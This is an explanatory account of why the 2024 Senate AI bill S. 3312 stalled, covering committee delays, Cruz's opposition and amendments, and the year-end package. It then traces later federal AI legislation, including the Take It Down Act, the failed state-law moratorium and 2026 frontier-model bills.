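A 2026 draft bill would set one federal standard for developing the most advanced models and leave states most of their power over how people use AI, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. S. 3312, by contrast, would have put new federal rules mainly on the uses of AI, where states such as Colorado were already legislating.

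## Why did the Senate never vote on it, in 2024 or since?

S. 3312 finished committee work late, and a late bill needs almost everyone's agreement to pass. Reporters documented the delays and Cruz's opposition at the time. Schumer's reasons for never bringing the bill to the floor have to be inferred, but what happened to other bills from the same markup helps narrow them down.

### The wait for a markup

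S. 3312 was not among the several AI bills that the committee pulled from a meeting planned for 1 May 2024. The Benton Institute's *Executive Session* (2024), which preserves the meeting notice, lists two AI bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the CREATE AI Act, the second of which would have given researchers shared computing power and data. Communications Daily's *Senate Commerce Sets Wednesday Spectrum and National Security Act Markup* (2024) names the same two.

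Axios' *Senate Commerce to take up AI bills next week* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Committee would probably vote on S. 3312 on 22 May. A committee spokesperson said nothing was scheduled, and the committee never formally announced the meeting. If the sources were right, the bill was delayed by ten weeks. The six months before 22 May are harder to explain, although the committee was busy with a large aviation bill and senators were waiting for Schumer's AI roadmap.

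The next obstacle was a dispute over radio frequencies. Cantwell wanted to restore the government's power to auction them and spend the proceeds on Biden administration programmes, including broadband subsidies. Cruz and Thune had a rival bill. In Axios' *Senate Commerce scheduling delays tech action* (2024), a Senate aide accused Republicans of slowing the AI bills by "throwing sand in the gears" over the auctions. Todd Young, a Republican, also blamed the auction talks for delaying the AI bills he had introduced. The dispute probably helped to delay Thune's own bill too.

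Each party blamed the other. Cruz said the chair controlled the markup, while Cantwell's spokesperson pointed to Cruz's opposition to the auction bill. The coming election made compromise harder. Roll Call's *Senate spectrum bill markup scrapped over partisan differences* (2024) quoted the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist urging Senate Republicans not to "tie President Trump's hands" by voting for Democratic bills so late in an election year. Norquist was writing about the auction bill, but a Republican could have applied the same reasoning to AI bills.

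### What Cruz won and lost at the markup

When the committee finally met on 31 July, it approved ten AI bills, by DLA Piper's count. Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the meeting, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One would have replaced the entire text of the Future of AI Innovation Act with one that included a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department, which could have included the standards in S. 3312.

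Cruz did not call up that amendment for a vote, but forced roll calls on three others to the same bill, as the Forbes recording shows:

| Cruz's amendment | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban compulsory environmental assessments of AI | Failed, 14–12 |
| Rescind Biden's executive order on AI | Failed, 14–12 |
| Require Congress to approve international agreements on regulating AI | Failed, 15–11 |

Thune voted for all three.

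Published accounts disagree about whether any of Cruz's amendments passed. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) said that Cruz "unsuccessfully offered a series of amendments", while Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* correctly said that several passed. Klobuchar's motion to approve the Future of AI Innovation Act included two Cruz amendments, so the committee adopted them in the same voice vote as the bill, without debating them separately or recording a roll call on them.

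Section 304 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains the language that MeriTalk attributed to Cruz. It would have required the president to bar federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, including that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Agencies also could not have encouraged companies to design AI systems to avoid "disparate impacts", meaning worse outcomes for a group legally protected from discrimination. Democrats wanted the bill, and accepting this section was a substantial concession.

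Klobuchar's motions on an AI education bill, a bill on outside evaluators for AI systems, and the CREATE AI Act also included amendments from Cruz. Her motion on S. 3312 included only the replacement text she and Thune had written. Of the five AI bills the committee took up individually, S. 3312 was the only one without a separate Cruz amendment. Cruz told the committee that he and the sponsors had not agreed on the bill's scope.

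Schmitt's amendment brought the election into the debate on S. 3312. It would have stopped the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, from going ahead with planned rules on AI in political advertising. Klobuchar said she had not expected it to come up and called the issue a "hair-on-fire moment". Thune had signed a letter with Schmitt and Cruz objecting to the commission's plan. The amendment failed 14–12, but it put the bill's two leaders on opposite sides of a question their bill did not address.

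### One senator's objection

After the markup, the consultancy FGS Global reported that Cruz would oppose the AI bills unless the sponsors amended them before they reached the floor. Because the bill depended on unanimous consent, his objection alone could have stopped it, and other Republicans were likely to take his view seriously.

Cruz was probably not the only senator opposed to S. 3312. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records seven votes against the CREATE AI Act, which did not regulate companies. There is no such count for S. 3312 because it received a voice vote, but senators who disliked the CREATE AI Act had more reason to dislike a bill with fines and mandatory standards.

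The threat of a hold is the strongest documented reason for the stall, but FGS Global did not report that a hold was actually placed. Thune had promised at the markup to keep working on Cruz's concerns, and the two may have narrowed their differences in private.

Schumer could still have tried to pass the bill over an objection. On the day of the markup, Thune asked for a floor vote, and Schumer's spokesperson had told Axios in June that Schumer wanted the committee's bipartisan AI bills to move as quickly as possible. But overcoming an objection would have taken days of Senate time that Schumer needed for judges and government funding, and it could have meant votes on Republican amendments. At the markup, Schmitt complained that senators never got floor votes on amendments "unless they're sure to fail". Schumer had little reason to make an exception for a bill that would have reopened the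 argument about AI and political speech just before an election.

### Did the late filing matter?

Cantwell did not formally report S. 3312 until 18 December, but this was probably not the decisive reason it failed, because the Senate could have acted without waiting for her.

The Senate did that with the Take It Down Act, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill against fake explicit images. The committee had approved it on the same day as S. 3312 and had not reported it either. On 3 December, according to LegiPlex, the Senate removed the bill from the committee by unanimous consent and passed it by voice vote. Schumer offered the replacement text on Cruz's behalf. The Senate could have passed S. 3312 the same way if no senator had objected.

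Cantwell did not single out S. 3312 for delay either. She reported the CREATE AI Act on 17 December, according to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*, and the Future of AI Innovation Act the next day. The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024* lists 17 December as the date she reported the TEST AI Act, which concerns government facilities for testing AI. These bills and S. 3312 were within five places of each other on the Senate calendar. Cantwell seems to have been clearing a backlog before the session ended, with little prospect of separate votes on any of the bills.

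### The year-end package

Few people following the bills in August expected separate votes. Mintz thought the bills were unlikely to pass during that Congress and suggested that Schumer was hoping to attach AI provisions to legislation that had to pass by the end of the year. DLA Piper named the annual defence bill as one possibility, since Congress had used it for technology measures before. The firm's head of AI policy, Tony Samp, told Axios that November and December had "always been the window for eventual compromise on AI legislation".

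Congress ran out of time without reaching much of a compromise. It passed the defence bill in December with provisions on military AI, but without the Future of AI Innovation Act or the CREATE AI Act. The bill to keep the government funded was another chance, and its first version, published on 17 December, included the Take It Down Act. Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked that version the next day, and House leaders replaced it with a much shorter one that left the act out.

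The package's failure weakens any explanation based only on S. 3312's mandates, because bills that had voluntary standards, more industry support and versions approved by House committees failed too. The mandates may have kept S. 3312 off the list of priorities for the package, but they cannot explain why the package fell apart.

### What the election changed

Republicans won the presidency and the Senate on 5 November. Eight days later, Republican senators chose Thune as their next leader, and Cruz was in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Republicans who wanted a weaker AI bill, or none, now only had to wait until January.

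The election result also gave Thune less reason to call in favours to pass the bill in December, because he could expect to control the schedule within weeks and would no longer have to ask Schumer for a vote. This is an inference from the timing, and Thune may have pressed for the bill in private. But the election cannot have been the original cause of the stall, because Cruz's opposition and the missed May markup both came months earlier.

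### What the Take It Down Act shows

Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act in January 2025, after the House had failed to act on the Senate's version. The Senate passed it again in February, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated fakes, without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks.

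Cruz had warned strongly against regulation, but his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law, lets the Federal Trade Commission act against platforms that ignore removal requests. S. 3312's failure therefore can't be explained by Republicans blocking any AI bill that placed duties on companies.

One difference was that the Take It Down Act was narrower than S. 3312, which covered areas ranging from power grids to college admissions. At the markup, Cruz had called the Take It Down Act "a tailored solution to a real problem". Its supporters could point to teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, while the sponsors of S. 3312 had no comparable victims to cite.

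But the two bills differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that narrowness was decisive. Ted Cruz, the senator most likely to object to S. 3312, was the lead sponsor of the Take It Down Act. That bill also had a House companion and, in 2025, the public support of Melania Trump, the first lady. It failed to become law in 2024 even though Cruz backed it and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent.

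### Thune in charge of the floor

Thune became majority leader on 3 January 2025. If Schumer's control of the schedule had been the main obstacle, the bill's prospects should have improved, but neither Thune nor Klobuchar appears to have reintroduced it. Senators did bring back at least one other AI bill from the markup, since LegiPlex lists a 2025 version of the TEST AI Act among the bills similar to S. 3312. However, LegiPlex's list is weak evidence that S. 3312 itself was not revived, because a successor could have a new name and a different text.

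A majority leader can schedule a vote but cannot easily make a committee chair approve a bill. Any new version would probably have gone to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. Thune also had to lead the Republican conference, including senators who had opposed even the CREATE AI Act. Pushing a bill that divided them would have been politically riskier for him as leader than as one of eight sponsors.

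Trump had also removed one of Thune's main arguments by revoking Biden's executive order. At the markup, Thune had called S. 3312 a "pragmatic, fact-based and risk-based alternative" to the order. This gave Republicans who disliked the order a reason to accept some regulation. After the order was revoked, those senators no longer needed an alternative.

Klobuchar has kept working to address fake images and recordings. In August 2025, after a fake video of her spread online, she called for a law that would let people have unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness taken down. That proposal is much closer to the Take It Down Act than to S. 3312.

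### From federal duties to limits on the states

By mid-2025, Republican leaders were focused on state AI laws, which S. 3312 would have left in place. The House version of Trump's tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. Cruz rewrote the moratorium for the Senate, tying it to federal broadband money, and Thune brought the tax and spending bill to the floor with Cruz's version in it.

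Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium but tried to negotiate with Cruz. They discussed cutting it to five years and adding exceptions, but could not agree on wording that would let states protect people from abuses of AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). She then joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in seeking to remove it, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

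Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the moratorium. Cruz, who StateScoop reported had led a sustained effort to keep it, voted for removal after the deal with Blackburn collapsed, as did Thune. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against removal. Still, the vote showed that supporters of preemption could not hold a majority together without offering something to replace the state laws. Blackburn doubted that Congress could provide a replacement, saying, "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology."

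Cruz published a framework for AI legislation that September, along with a bill called the SANDBOX Act. The bill would have let companies ask the White House science office to exempt their AI products from federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. Applicants would have had to describe the risks and how they planned to limit them. S. 3312 would have made similar explanations mandatory for companies, whereas Cruz's bill required them only from those seeking an exemption.

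Supporters of preemption failed again in late 2025, when they tried to pass it through the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to propose a national framework. An executive order cannot displace state laws by itself, so the administration still needed Congress to override them.

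By 2026 the debate had moved far from S. 3312. Sen. Blackburn drafted a broad bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory*, whose stated aims include promoting innovation, protecting children and creators, and stopping censorship. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and a September 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal both concentrate on the most advanced models rather than on how a bank or power company uses AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release.

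The Senate Commerce Committee has continued to advance narrower bills. At a 2026 markup chaired by Cruz, it approved one bill on chatbots and another on the safety of AI toys, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Cruz had helped write the replacement text for the chatbot bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican.
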